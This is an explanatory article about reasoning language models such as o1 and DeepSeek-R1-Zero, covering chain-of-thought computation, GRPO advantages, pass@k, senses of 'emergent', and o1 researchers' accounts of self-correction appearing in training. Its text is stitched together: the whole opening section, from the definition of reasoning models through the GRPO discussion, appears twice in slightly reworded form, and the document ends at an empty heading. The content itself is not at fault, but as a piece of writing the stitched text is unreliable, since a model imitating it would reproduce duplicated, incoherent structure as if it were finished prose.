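# New behaviour in language models that think longer, and why researchers called it a turning point

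## What it means for a model to think longer and behave in a new way

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out long working before it answers. Early examples are o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, researchers training such models saw them point out errors in their working, go back and try another approach, though nobody had shown them how. Many of those researchers considered this more important than a better test score. Other researchers have since argued that the models could already do this before the training began, or that the reconsideration visible in their working rarely improves an answer.

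The dispute depends on how a language model produces text, what its training rewards, how researchers recognise a change of mind in that text, and what they mean by "emergent" behaviour.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and this repeats until the text is complete. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) stress in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that the model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it can use that result as input just as it uses the question.

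Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability. The result is a base model. Many developers finish this training with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data, often mathematics, code and reasoning text.

A base model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. After a textbook exercise, the most likely continuation may be the next exercise. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models with no other text around them, and had another model judge whether each response was an attempt at an answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had the lowest rate of answering. The Qwen2.5 models, which many academic groups use, answered every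 time, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had mixed question-and-answer pairs into the training text. The DeepSeek and Llama models answered more often when the question was placed in a template, a few lines of text introducing an assistant that will reason and then reply. Base models therefore differ considerably in their exposure to worked solutions, which makes it harder to tell what a model could do before it learned to reason at length.

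### Why writing steps adds computation

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. The newsletter Understanding AI gives a small example in *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*. The expression 2+5+4+5−12+7−5 has probably never appeared in a model's training text, so the model hasn't learned what should follow it. But "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" have appeared many times. A model that writes out the problem as six small calculations reaches the answer, 6, through familiar steps.

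Familiarity is only part of the explanation. To produce one token, a model passes its input through a fixed number of layers. If each step of a calculation depends on the result of the one before, a model that must answer immediately has to fit every step into those layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly what very shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. If the same kind of model first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

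Researchers trained models on four tasks, with and without a trace of written intermediate steps. Adding numbers modulo a fixed value can be done in parallel, and one layer was enough for the simplest version. Complexity theorists believe the other three tasks (composing permutations, repeated squaring and evaluating a circuit) must be done step by step. On these, models without a trace needed many layers or failed altogether, while models with a trace needed only a few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace adds little power if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and a good deal more if it grows in proportion to the input's length.

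These theorems concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that any particular sentence in a real trace helps the model reach its answer. A thousand tokens of trace allow a long serial calculation, but the model may not carry one out.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to the computation its developers used to train it. Writing a longer trace uses more of it, and so does sampling many separate answers. In its announcement of o1, quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* (2024), OpenAI reported that performance rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking. "Thinking longer" is shorthand for writing more tokens before the answer, and implies nothing about inner experience.

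Longer traces also give a model more chances to go wrong. Understanding AI gives the example of a 50-step problem with a 2% chance of error at each step, which the model would get right about 36% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that caught and repaired half of its errors would get it right about 60% of the time. If models can catch their own errors, that ability matters more as traces get longer.

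### One round of reinforcement learning

Base models are trained by imitation learning, in which the developer supplies text and the model learns to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead attempts a problem and a program checks the final answer, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known one or running tests on code. Training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed.

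Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used rule for turning those verdicts into changes in the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. Suppose that a model answers one problem eight times and that two of the answers are correct. The checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short formula for the standard deviation when k of G answers are correct, √(k(G−k))/G, which here comes to √12/8 = 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage, a score for how it did against the rest of its group:

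advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The eight advantages add up to zero. Each one depends entirely on how its answer compares with the others in the group, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises. The same correct answer would have earned +2.65 if it had been the only correct one in its group.

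Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability, in context, of each token in the two correct answers and lowers that of each token in the six wrong ones. (Two further terms in the formula keep any single update from changing the model too much.) The rule doesn't distinguish between tokens that helped and tokens that didn't. In a correct answer, a false start and a pointless remark get the same +1.73 as a brilliant substitution. If a wrong answer contains nine sound steps, a careful check and one slip at the end, every token gets −0.58, including those in the careful check. These misplaced credits and penalties even out only over many problems. Phrases that appear equally often in right and wrong answers are raised in some updates and lowered in others, so their probabilities tend to stay about the same, while habits that are more common in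 right answers become more frequent.

*DeepSeekMath*'s formula averages the training signal for each answer over its tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as it would be in a wrong answer of 200. Liu and colleagues point out that this can make wrong answers grow longer during training for no good reason. Growing answer length is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

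*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two equally weighted rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one for a correct answer and one for format, which required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of markers. The developers therefore rewarded the model for writing out its reasoning, but not for anything particular in it, such as checking or backtracking. They could instead have scored each step separately, which *DeepSeekMath* had tried with a second model as the judge. They also started directly from the base model without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, an approach known as zero RL.

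Because the checker scores only final answers, a behaviour can spread only if it appears in attempts that reach the right answer. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that are all wrong or all right, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. Using a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

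I don't think the word "appear" in Gandhi and colleagues' constraint is enough to establish where the new behaviour comes from.

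## What it means for a model to think longer and behave in a new way

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out lengthy working before it answers. Early examples are o1, which OpenAI released as a preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in 2025. In 2023 and 2024, researchers training such models saw them notice errors, go back and try another approach, though nobody had shown them how. Many of those researchers thought this mattered more than a better test score. Others have since argued that the models could already do this before the training, or that the reconsidering they write out rarely improves an answer.

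The dispute depends on how a language model produces text, what the training rewards, how researchers recognise a change of mind in that text, and what they mean when they call a behaviour "emergent".

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, and adds it to the end of the sequence. The model runs again on the longer sequence, and the process repeats until the text is complete. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the feature of this loop that matters most here, which is that the model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written down an intermediate result, it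 takes that result as input in the same way as the question.

Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually comes next. This produces a base model. Many developers finish with a stage called mid-training, which uses selected data, often mathematics, code and reasoning text.

A base model continues text, so it may follow a textbook exercise with the next exercise instead of an answer. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text, and had another model judge whether each response attempted an answer. DeepSeek-V3-Base, the starting point for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, attempted answers least often. The Qwen2.5 models, which are often used to try to reproduce DeepSeek's result, did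 so every time, and the researchers suspect that Qwen's developers had mixed question-and-answer pairs into the training text. The DeepSeek and Llama models were more likely to attempt an answer when the question was placed in a template, a few lines of text describing an assistant that reasons and then replies. Base models therefore differ considerably in their exposure to worked solutions, which makes it harder to tell what a model could do before it learned to reason at length.

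### Why writing steps adds computation

A model's reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text it writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a newsletter article about o1, gives the example of 2+5+4+5−12+7−5. This expression has probably never appeared in a model's training text, so the model has no ready continuation for it. Small sums like "2+5=7" and "7+4=11" probably have appeared there, so a model that writes the expression out as six small sums gets to 6 through familiar steps.

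Besides familiarity, the number of steps a model can compute in sequence also matters. A model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. If each step of a calculation depends on the previous result, a model that must answer at once has to fit the whole chain into those layers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a model with fixed depth and fixed numerical precision, answering directly, can solve only problems in a class called AC⁰, roughly those that very shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can compute. If the same kind of model first writes T intermediate tokens, it can solve any problem that a circuit with T gates can solve.

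They also trained models on four tasks. Adding numbers modulo a fixed value can be done in parallel, and one layer was enough for the simplest version. Complexity theorists believe the other three (composing permutations, repeated squaring, evaluating a circuit) must be done step by step. Models without a trace needed many layers for these three or failed altogether, while models with a trace succeeded once they had a few layers. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a trace that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, and one that grows in proportion to the input's length adds more.

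These theorems describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights. They don't guarantee that training will find that setting, or that any particular sentence in a real trace contributes to the answer. A trace of a thousand tokens allows a long serial calculation, but the model may not carry one out.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. A model can use more of it by writing a longer trace or by sampling many separate answers. OpenAI reported in its o1 announcement that performance rose with both more reinforcement learning and more time spent thinking (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*). "Thinking longer" is shorthand for writing more tokens before the answer and is not a claim about inner experience.

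Longer traces also give a model more chances to go wrong. Understanding AI gives the example of a 50-step problem with a 2% chance of error at each step, which a model would solve about 36% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a model that caught and fixed half of its errors would solve it about 60% of the time. If models can really catch their own errors, that ability matters more as traces get longer.

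### One round of reinforcement learning

Developers train base models by imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce text they supply. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model instead attempts a problem, a program checks the final answer, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the ones that passed. The program can compare a mathematical answer with a known one, or run tests on code.

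Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a widely used rule for turning those verdicts into changes in the weights. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. Suppose that a model answers one problem eight times and that two of the answers are correct. The checker gives 1 to each correct answer and 0 to each wrong one, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give a short formula for the standard deviation when k of G answers are correct, √(k(G−k))/G, which here comes to √12/8 = 0.433. Each answer then gets an advantage, a score for how it did against the rest of its group:

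advantage = (reward − mean reward) / standard deviation

| Answers | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 6 wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The eight advantages add up to zero. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) emphasises that they are also entirely relative. The same correct answer would have received +2.65 if it had been the only correct one in its group.

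Every token in an answer then receives that answer's advantage. The update raises the probability of each token, in its context, in the two correct answers and lowers it in the six wrong ones. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much. The rule does not distinguish the tokens that helped from those that didn't. A false start, a pointless remark and a brilliant substitution in the same correct answer all get +1.73. A careful check gets −0.58 if it appears in a wrong answer, even one with nine sound steps and a single slip at the end. These misplaced credits even out only over many problems. Phrases that appear equally often in right and wrong answers are raised about as much as they are lowered, so their probabilities tend to stay the same, while habits that are more common in right answers become more frequent.

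The training formula in *DeepSeekMath* divides each answer's effect by its number of tokens, so a token in a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 200. Liu and colleagues point out that this can make wrong answers grow needlessly longer during training. An increase in answer length is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that a model has learned to reflect.

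*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists two equally weighted rewards for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, one for a correct answer and one for putting its reasoning between a pair of markers. Neither rewarded checking, backtracking or any other particular content in the reasoning. The developers could instead have used a second model to score each step separately, as DeepSeek's researchers had tried in their earlier work on GRPO. They also started directly from the base model, without first showing it worked examples of reasoning, an approach that researchers call zero RL.

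The checker evaluates only final answers, so reinforcement learning can amplify a behaviour only if it appears in successful attempts, a limit that Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*. The model learns nothing from a group with no successful attempt, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all the answers are correct. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight attempts will contain no correct answer. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all wrong on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates.

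This limit only partly settles where the new behaviour comes from, because a behaviour can "appear" in one attempt in five or in one attempt in a hundred thousand. Training that makes an extremely rare behaviour routine has arguably produced something new, even though every piece of that behaviour was already there to be amplified.

### Recognising a change of mind

In self-verification, a model checks its own intermediate or final result within the trace. In backtracking, it abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier point. It can also try another method, whether or not the previous one failed. Here is an invented trace with all three, for the question "Two numbers add up to 10 and multiply to 20. What do their squares add up to?"

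> The numbers solve x² − 10x + 20 = 0, so they are 5 + √5 and 5 − √5. Squaring gives 25 + 5 = 30 and 25 − 5 = 20, which total 50. Let me check with decimals. 7.24² is about 52.4 and 2.76² is about 7.6, which makes 60. That doesn't match. Wait, I left out the middle term when I squared. I'll go back to 5 + √5 and 5 − √5. Their squares are 30 + 10√5 and 30 − 10√5, which total 60. I can also use (x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy, so 100 = x² + y² + 40, which gives 60 again.

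The decimal check is self-verification, the return to the two roots is backtracking, and the use of the identity in the last sentence is another method. "Wait" is a revision marker, a word that marks the start of a second look. Although the check and the extra method look equally thoughtful, in this trace the check led to the correction of a wrong answer and the extra method changed nothing.

A puzzle in Understanding AI illustrates what can happen when a model doesn't backtrack. The task was to seat fifteen wedding guests at five tables when several of them refused to sit together. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, filled three tables and was left with three guests who all had to be kept apart and only two tables, but seated them anyway. The preview of o1 revised its plan several times and found an arrangement that worked.

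To count these behaviours over thousands of traces, researchers either search for phrases that signal revision or ask another model to classify the text. Gandhi and colleagues used a model to find passages that contradict and replace earlier steps. Searching for phrases can overcount, because a trace can include "wait, let me check" and then repeat itself. It can also undercount, because a model can check its work without saying so. In the same experiments, a small Qwen model at first wrote verdicts on its attempts, such as that a product was too high. Later in training, it tried candidate solutions until one fitted, without writing such verdicts.

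### Counting tries: pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem on 2% of tries has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@256 of 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. Someone who looked at single answers would say that the model can't solve the problem, even though it almost always succeeds at least once in 256 tries. If training then raised the success rate to 60%, pass@1 would rise thirtyfold, but pass@256 would hardly change.

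In practice, nobody knows p exactly. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that using a measured success rate in the formula gives values that are consistently too low. The remedy is to generate more than k answers, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that k answers drawn from the full set would all be wrong.

The formula also applies to only one problem at a time. A model with an average success rate of 2% on a hundred problems might have a 2% chance on each, which gives a pass@256 of about 99%. Or it might always solve two and never the other ninety-eight, in which case its pass@k stays at 2% however many times it tries. Pass@k also assumes that somebody can tell which answer is right. Without a way to check, a user with 256 conflicting answers is not much better off than a user with one.

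### Five meanings of "emergent"

Rogers and Luccioni (2023), in *Position: Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, found at least four distinct uses of "emergent properties" in research on language models. For reasoning models it helps to keep five apart:

- Nobody demonstrated the behaviour. This can mean that no training text of any kind contained it, or only that the reinforcement learning included no worked examples. Ordinary text is full of people correcting themselves, so the stricter version is very hard to satisfy.
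- The training did not reward it directly. Checking and backtracking qualify under the reward rule above.
- The developers were not looking for it. In one usage that Rogers and Luccioni record, a property counts as emergent even if the model was trained for it, so long as the developers were unaware of it.
- It arrived suddenly, either between one model and the next or between two checkpoints, which are saved copies of the same model at different points in its training.
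- Nobody could have predicted it from smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls this definition, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2022, the most used in the academic literature. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, repeat a standard example: on three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%, though some jumps of this kind flatten out under a more gradual measure of success.

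A behaviour can be emergent in one sense and not in another. The addition result was sudden, but the training text presumably contained sums. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not rewarded for backtracking, but its developers wanted new ways of reasoning and left out worked examples because they expected unrestricted training to produce them. A habit that is neither rewarded nor demonstrated can also develop gradually over months.

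The phrase "aha moment" has a similar problem. *DeepSeek-R1* uses it for two things that need separate evidence: a point in training when the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent, and a single trace in which the model stopped and started again.

Krakauer and colleagues reserve the word "emergence" for cases where a system has formed new, simpler internal representations that account for its performance. They think "learning" and "compression" describe nearly everything else well enough. Their complaint is reasonable, but the broader use of "emergence" is too widespread to undo, so readers of this literature have to work out each time which sense an author means.

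### Where the views part

Some researchers think reinforcement learning created the new behaviour, because rewarding correct answers led models to strategies they had not learned in earlier training. Others think models had already learned it from their earlier training data, and reinforcement learning only made it more frequent. A third group thinks a model's visible revisions to its reasoning seldom improve its answer, regardless of how it learned to make them.

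Only the first two of these compete directly, because they give different origins for the behaviour. Researchers can test where it comes from by reading what base models write before any reinforcement learning, and by changing the data that goes into them. Whether the behaviour helps is a separate question, and someone who believes that training created it could still find that it does little. Researchers can test this by comparing the answer a model was about to give with the one it gave after reconsidering.

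Researchers also disagree about whether training extends what a model can solve or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. They usually test this by comparing pass@k at large k before and after training. The last question is whether the change was a break with earlier models or a period of fast but ordinary progress. An inherited habit might still count as a break if it spread through a model's traces in a few hundred training steps, and a new habit might not if it took years to become useful.

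## How the first developers of reasoning models became convinced

The researchers who trained o1 were among the first to say that something important had changed. Three of them explained how they had come to believe it in Sequoia Capital's October 2024 podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, about three weeks after OpenAI announced the model. Brown and Lightman tell similar stories. They had wanted a language model that could notice a mistake and go back, but they didn't know how to build one. Then a model they had trained to reason at length started doing it.

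### What they had tried before

In 2021, early in its work on reasoning, OpenAI tested one of its models on grade-school word problems, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, a newspaper article from autumn 2026. The model scored 55%, and a group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, remembers jumping up and down at the result.

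Giambattista Parascandolo joined OpenAI that year to work on reasoning. He returned to his first slides in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a recorded talk for the company's online forum. He had asked GPT-3 how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilos. GPT-3 answered 46 kilos, which is the number of bags. When he told it to think about the problem first, it worked out 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and correctly totalled 322. Telling the model to think first took no extra training, but it was unreliable and soon stopped bringing further improvement. Parascandolo says neither GPT-3 nor GPT-4 would get much better at a task if given more time for it.

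He blames the training text, because people rarely write down their inner monologue. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, agrees in Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*. McGrew says almost all published text is the end product of somebody's thinking, so a model trained on it isn't trained on the thinking itself. He says OpenAI began seriously developing reasoning in 2021.

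Brown came to the problem from work on game-playing programs. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, took about 30 seconds per move, and Brown says it was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to move instantly. It used that time for Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations of a game. The technique suits Go but doesn't work for poker, the subject of Brown's early research. He wanted a way for language models to use extra time that wasn't tied to one kind of problem.

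Lightman had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to make models better at mathematics, and his team had built several special-purpose systems for it. He says he was less confident than Brown that the new approach would work. Akkaya had expected progress to come from robotics. When an audience member at the forum talk asked about failed experiments, one speaker guessed there had been hundreds.

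Outsiders heard about the work through leaks. Journalists reported on an OpenAI project called Q* in November 2023 and on one called Strawberry in July 2024. That month, Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) discussed the company's new five-level scale for measuring progress in AI, and suggested that "reasoning" would probably be as hard to define as the vaguer goals it was supposed to clarify. Strawberry became o1. As far as Lightman can tell, the code name came from a box of strawberries that somebody was eating when the project needed one. It had nothing to do with the popular question about how many r's are in the word, although the team worried about a leak when that question began to spread online. Neither Lightman nor Brown gives a date for the results that convinced him, so it is unclear from the interview whether the Q* reports were about those results.

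### A better score and a different kind of trace

Lightman changed his mind after a training run in which the team used its new method. The resulting model scored higher on mathematics tests than anything they had built before, including the special-purpose systems. When they read its reasoning traces, they found that when the model got stuck, it would write something like "Wait, this is wrong. Let me take a step back" and look for another approach.

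Lightman had long hoped to see a model backtrack but had come to think he never would, because a language model only predicts the next token. His doubt was reasonable. A model can't delete what it has written, so a wrong step stays in its input and influences everything that follows. In text that people have edited for publication, one confident step usually follows another. To backtrack, the model has to write that the earlier step was wrong and then continue as though it weren't there. Nothing in the mechanism prevents this, but Lightman had read a great many traces in which it didn't happen.

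Brown recalls that the team wanted models to recognise mistakes, backtrack and try different approaches, and had long discussions about how to make them do it. Eventually they decided to at least try letting the model think for longer as a baseline, a simple method that more sophisticated ones are expected to beat. Brown says that the model then developed these abilities "almost emergently". He was impressed that they came from such a simple method, because simple methods are easier to scale up. Lightman remembers that Brown kept asking why they didn't let the model think for longer, and that the results improved when they did.

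If GPT-4 gained little from extra time, "letting" the model think for longer by raising the limit on its trace can't have been enough, and the team must also have trained it to use the additional tokens. Brown doesn't say whether the longer traces came first. The model may have begun writing longer traces and then learned to use the space, or the reward for correct answers may have encouraged checking and backtracking, which made the traces longer. Researchers who want to reproduce the behaviour would need to know, because they should work on length in the first case and on the reward in the second.

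The launch video for o1 includes similar recollections. A copy on VoiceTube, a site for language learners, has automatic subtitles that don't identify the speakers. One speaker had worked on mathematics and was frustrated that models never seemed to question their own errors, until an early o1 model scored higher on the tests and "started to question itself". This is so close to Lightman's story that the speaker may well be Lightman, so the video may not be independent confirmation.

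Another speaker in the video remembers when the team put more computation into reinforcement learning than before and the model produced coherent chains of thought that looked "meaningfully different". A third was persuaded when the team found that a model did even better if it developed its own chains of thought through reinforcement learning than if it was trained the obvious way, by imitating thinking that people had written out. Reinforcement learning isn't limited by how many worked solutions people can write, because a model can generate as many attempts as its developers have the resources to run and check.

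When the model worked on a geometric probability problem about points on a sphere, it wrote that it should visualise the situation, described where the points were, and reasoned from that description. Akkaya says she would have done the same, and she was surprised to see a model do it.

The interviewers also asked for an equivalent of move 37, the surprising move in AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. Lightman gave a more modest example. On one programming problem, o1 kept using a strange method, and colleagues who knew competitive programming tried to work out why. He thinks the model hadn't learned the normal solution and kept trying until it found something else that worked, rather than having a stroke of genius. His explanation tempers the more excited descriptions, but it also suggests that the behaviour might be valuable, because a model that keeps going after a failed attempt can sometimes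 solve a problem without having learned the right technique.

### Why the trace mattered as well as the score

The high score showed the team that their method worked on mathematics tests. The result was more significant because the method had beaten systems designed for mathematics. Designers of a special-purpose system build in what they know about one subject, and they have to start again for the next. If a general method does better, there is much less reason to build special-purpose systems. Still, a mathematics score is weak evidence of how the method will do on other subjects.

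The traces gave the team a reason to expect gains beyond mathematics, since a model that had learned to backtrack there might also do it with a faulty program or a bad plan. Akkaya says this gives her hope that the behaviour will generalise, though she adds that she doesn't know whether it will. Lightman was more cautious, pointing out that o1 was already better than he was at mathematics but worse at being a software engineer.

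The early evidence on other subjects was mixed. Ahmed El-Kishky, another o1 researcher, told the forum audience that reasoning didn't help with some tasks, such as personal writing and editing, and might hurt a little. In OpenAI's comparison, human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some natural-language tasks.

Brown thinks extra time helps when a correct answer is much easier to recognise than to find, which would explain most of this. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to solve but easy to check, whereas more time to think doesn't help someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan. A model has to notice a mistake before it can usefully go back, and mistakes are harder to notice in an essay than in an equation.

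One result from the launch is hard to reconcile with that explanation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results* reported only modest scores for o1 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. A solver can check a proposed rule against the examples, so trying again after a failure seems likely to help. The models of 2024 were bad at either proposing rules for pictures or checking them, and reconsidering wasn't enough to make up for it.

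### o1's scores on AIME

OpenAI published its main evidence on 12 September 2024 in *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of o1. The best-known results were for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students. OpenAI tested its models on the 2024 exams and reported several scores for each model, based on different numbers of sampled answers.

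| Model | One answer | Most common of 64 answers | Chosen from 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | not reported |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 93% |

The main text of the announcement gives GPT-4o a score of 12%, which matches neither figure in its appendix, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. To get the 93% in the last column, the company sampled 1,000 answers to each problem and ranked them with a separate learned scoring function. The claim that o1 placed among the top 500 students in the country is based on that score. At launch, customers could use o1-preview and a smaller model, o1-mini, but not o1 itself. With one answer per problem, o1-preview got fewer than half right.

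Even with those qualifications, the improvement was very large. The table also helps to rule out the explanation that o1 did better simply because it used more computation. Taking the most common of 64 answers from GPT-4o uses about 64 times as much computation as taking one, but it raised the score by only four points, which left it far below o1's score with a single answer. This kind of voting works when the correct answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one, and for GPT-4o on these problems it usually didn't.

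AIME no longer separates the best models. Mint reports that OpenAI's systems have since achieved perfect scores on it.

Jason Wei, who worked on o1, warned at the time that strong results on such tests don't necessarily mean users will notice a difference. In a comment that Willison quotes, he says that even as a scientist he struggled to find questions that GPT-4o failed and o1 answered well, and whose answers he could grade. When he did find one, o1 felt "totally magical".

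### The two scaling curves

OpenAI claimed that o1 improved with more reinforcement learning and with more thinking time. As evidence, it published a plot for each, and in both plots the model's accuracy on AIME, with one answer per problem, rose smoothly.

Brown thought these curves mattered more than anything o1 could do at the time. Developers had spent years improving language models by making them larger and training them on more text, and many people worried that the cost was becoming too high and the supply of text too small. The curves suggested that developers could also improve models by letting them think longer, which they had hardly begun to do. Brown concluded that models could improve much further than people had realised. Before the launch, he had wondered whether outsiders would see why the curves mattered, and he was surprised by how many did.

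Both plots, though, show computation on a logarithmic horizontal axis, where each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. If accuracy rose by 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase (these numbers are invented), going from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as much computation. A model that needed one minute per problem to reach 50% would need almost 17 hours to reach 80%. Brown accepts that longer thinking has diminishing returns.

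Training is another obstacle to longer thinking. When asked what stopped o1 from thinking for years, one of the forum speakers said that developers would not want to wait a year just to train a model that thinks for a year. The curves covered the range that OpenAI had tested, and the expectation that they would continue on harder problems was well informed but uncertain.

The curves also don't show that backtracking caused the improvement. A model that writes more can catch more of its errors, but it can also carry out longer calculations or consider more candidate answers without correcting itself. OpenAI didn't publish a breakdown of how much each contributed. The developers connected the rising curve with self-correction because they had seen self-correction in the traces. That evidence is suggestive, but they could have tested the connection by removing the corrections and measuring the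 change in score.

### Whether anyone trained o1 to correct itself

The developers say they wanted the behaviour. Brown's team had discussed how to produce it, and Lightman had been waiting to see it. In the forum talk, El-Kishky lists error correction among the "emergent behaviors" that come from reinforcement learning. A little later he goes through a trace in which o1 tries several approaches and corrects its errors, and calls this "the kind of reasoning behavior we wanted to elicit". The two remarks are compatible if "emergent" means that nobody taught the behaviour directly. It can't mean that the behaviour itself surprised the developers, although they were evidently surprised by how easily it appeared.

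OpenAI says that it trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning, but it has published little about how it scored the model's attempts. Lightman mentions in passing that the decisive run used the new method "with a bunch of fixes and changes and whatnot". Any of those changes could have made backtracking more likely. In its announcement, OpenAI says that it can't train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought, because it wants to monitor what the model would write without that pressure. This leaves open whether it rewarded individual steps for being correct. OpenAI also used a learned scoring function to choose among finished answers on AIME, but it hasn't said whether it used anything similar in training.

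The developers' claims about the training data are the easiest to doubt. McGrew says that because human thoughts are missing from the data, the model "had to figure it out for itself". But the o1 system card, a safety report by OpenAI (2024), lists "reasoning data" as a key component of the public data used to train o1 and o1-mini, which were also trained on custom datasets that the company developed. Hongyu Ren, who worked on o1-mini, told the forum audience that his team had given reasoning data extra weight in that model's pre-training, before any reinforcement learning.

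OpenAI hasn't said what this reasoning data looked like, and the kind of data matters. A model would learn very little about going back to fix mistakes from textbook solutions, in which every step is correct, but a lot from discussions in which people try something, find that it fails and start again. Even if McGrew is right that most thinking is never written down, o1 could still have been trained on many thousands of written corrections. The comparison in the launch video also suggests that OpenAI had trained some models on chains of thought written by people, although it doesn't show that o1 was trained on any of them.

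The testimony is good evidence for the narrower claim that the team didn't write a procedure for backtracking and didn't expect so simple a method to produce it. They probably know whether those things are true, and they had no obvious reason to understate their foresight.

### How far outsiders can check the story

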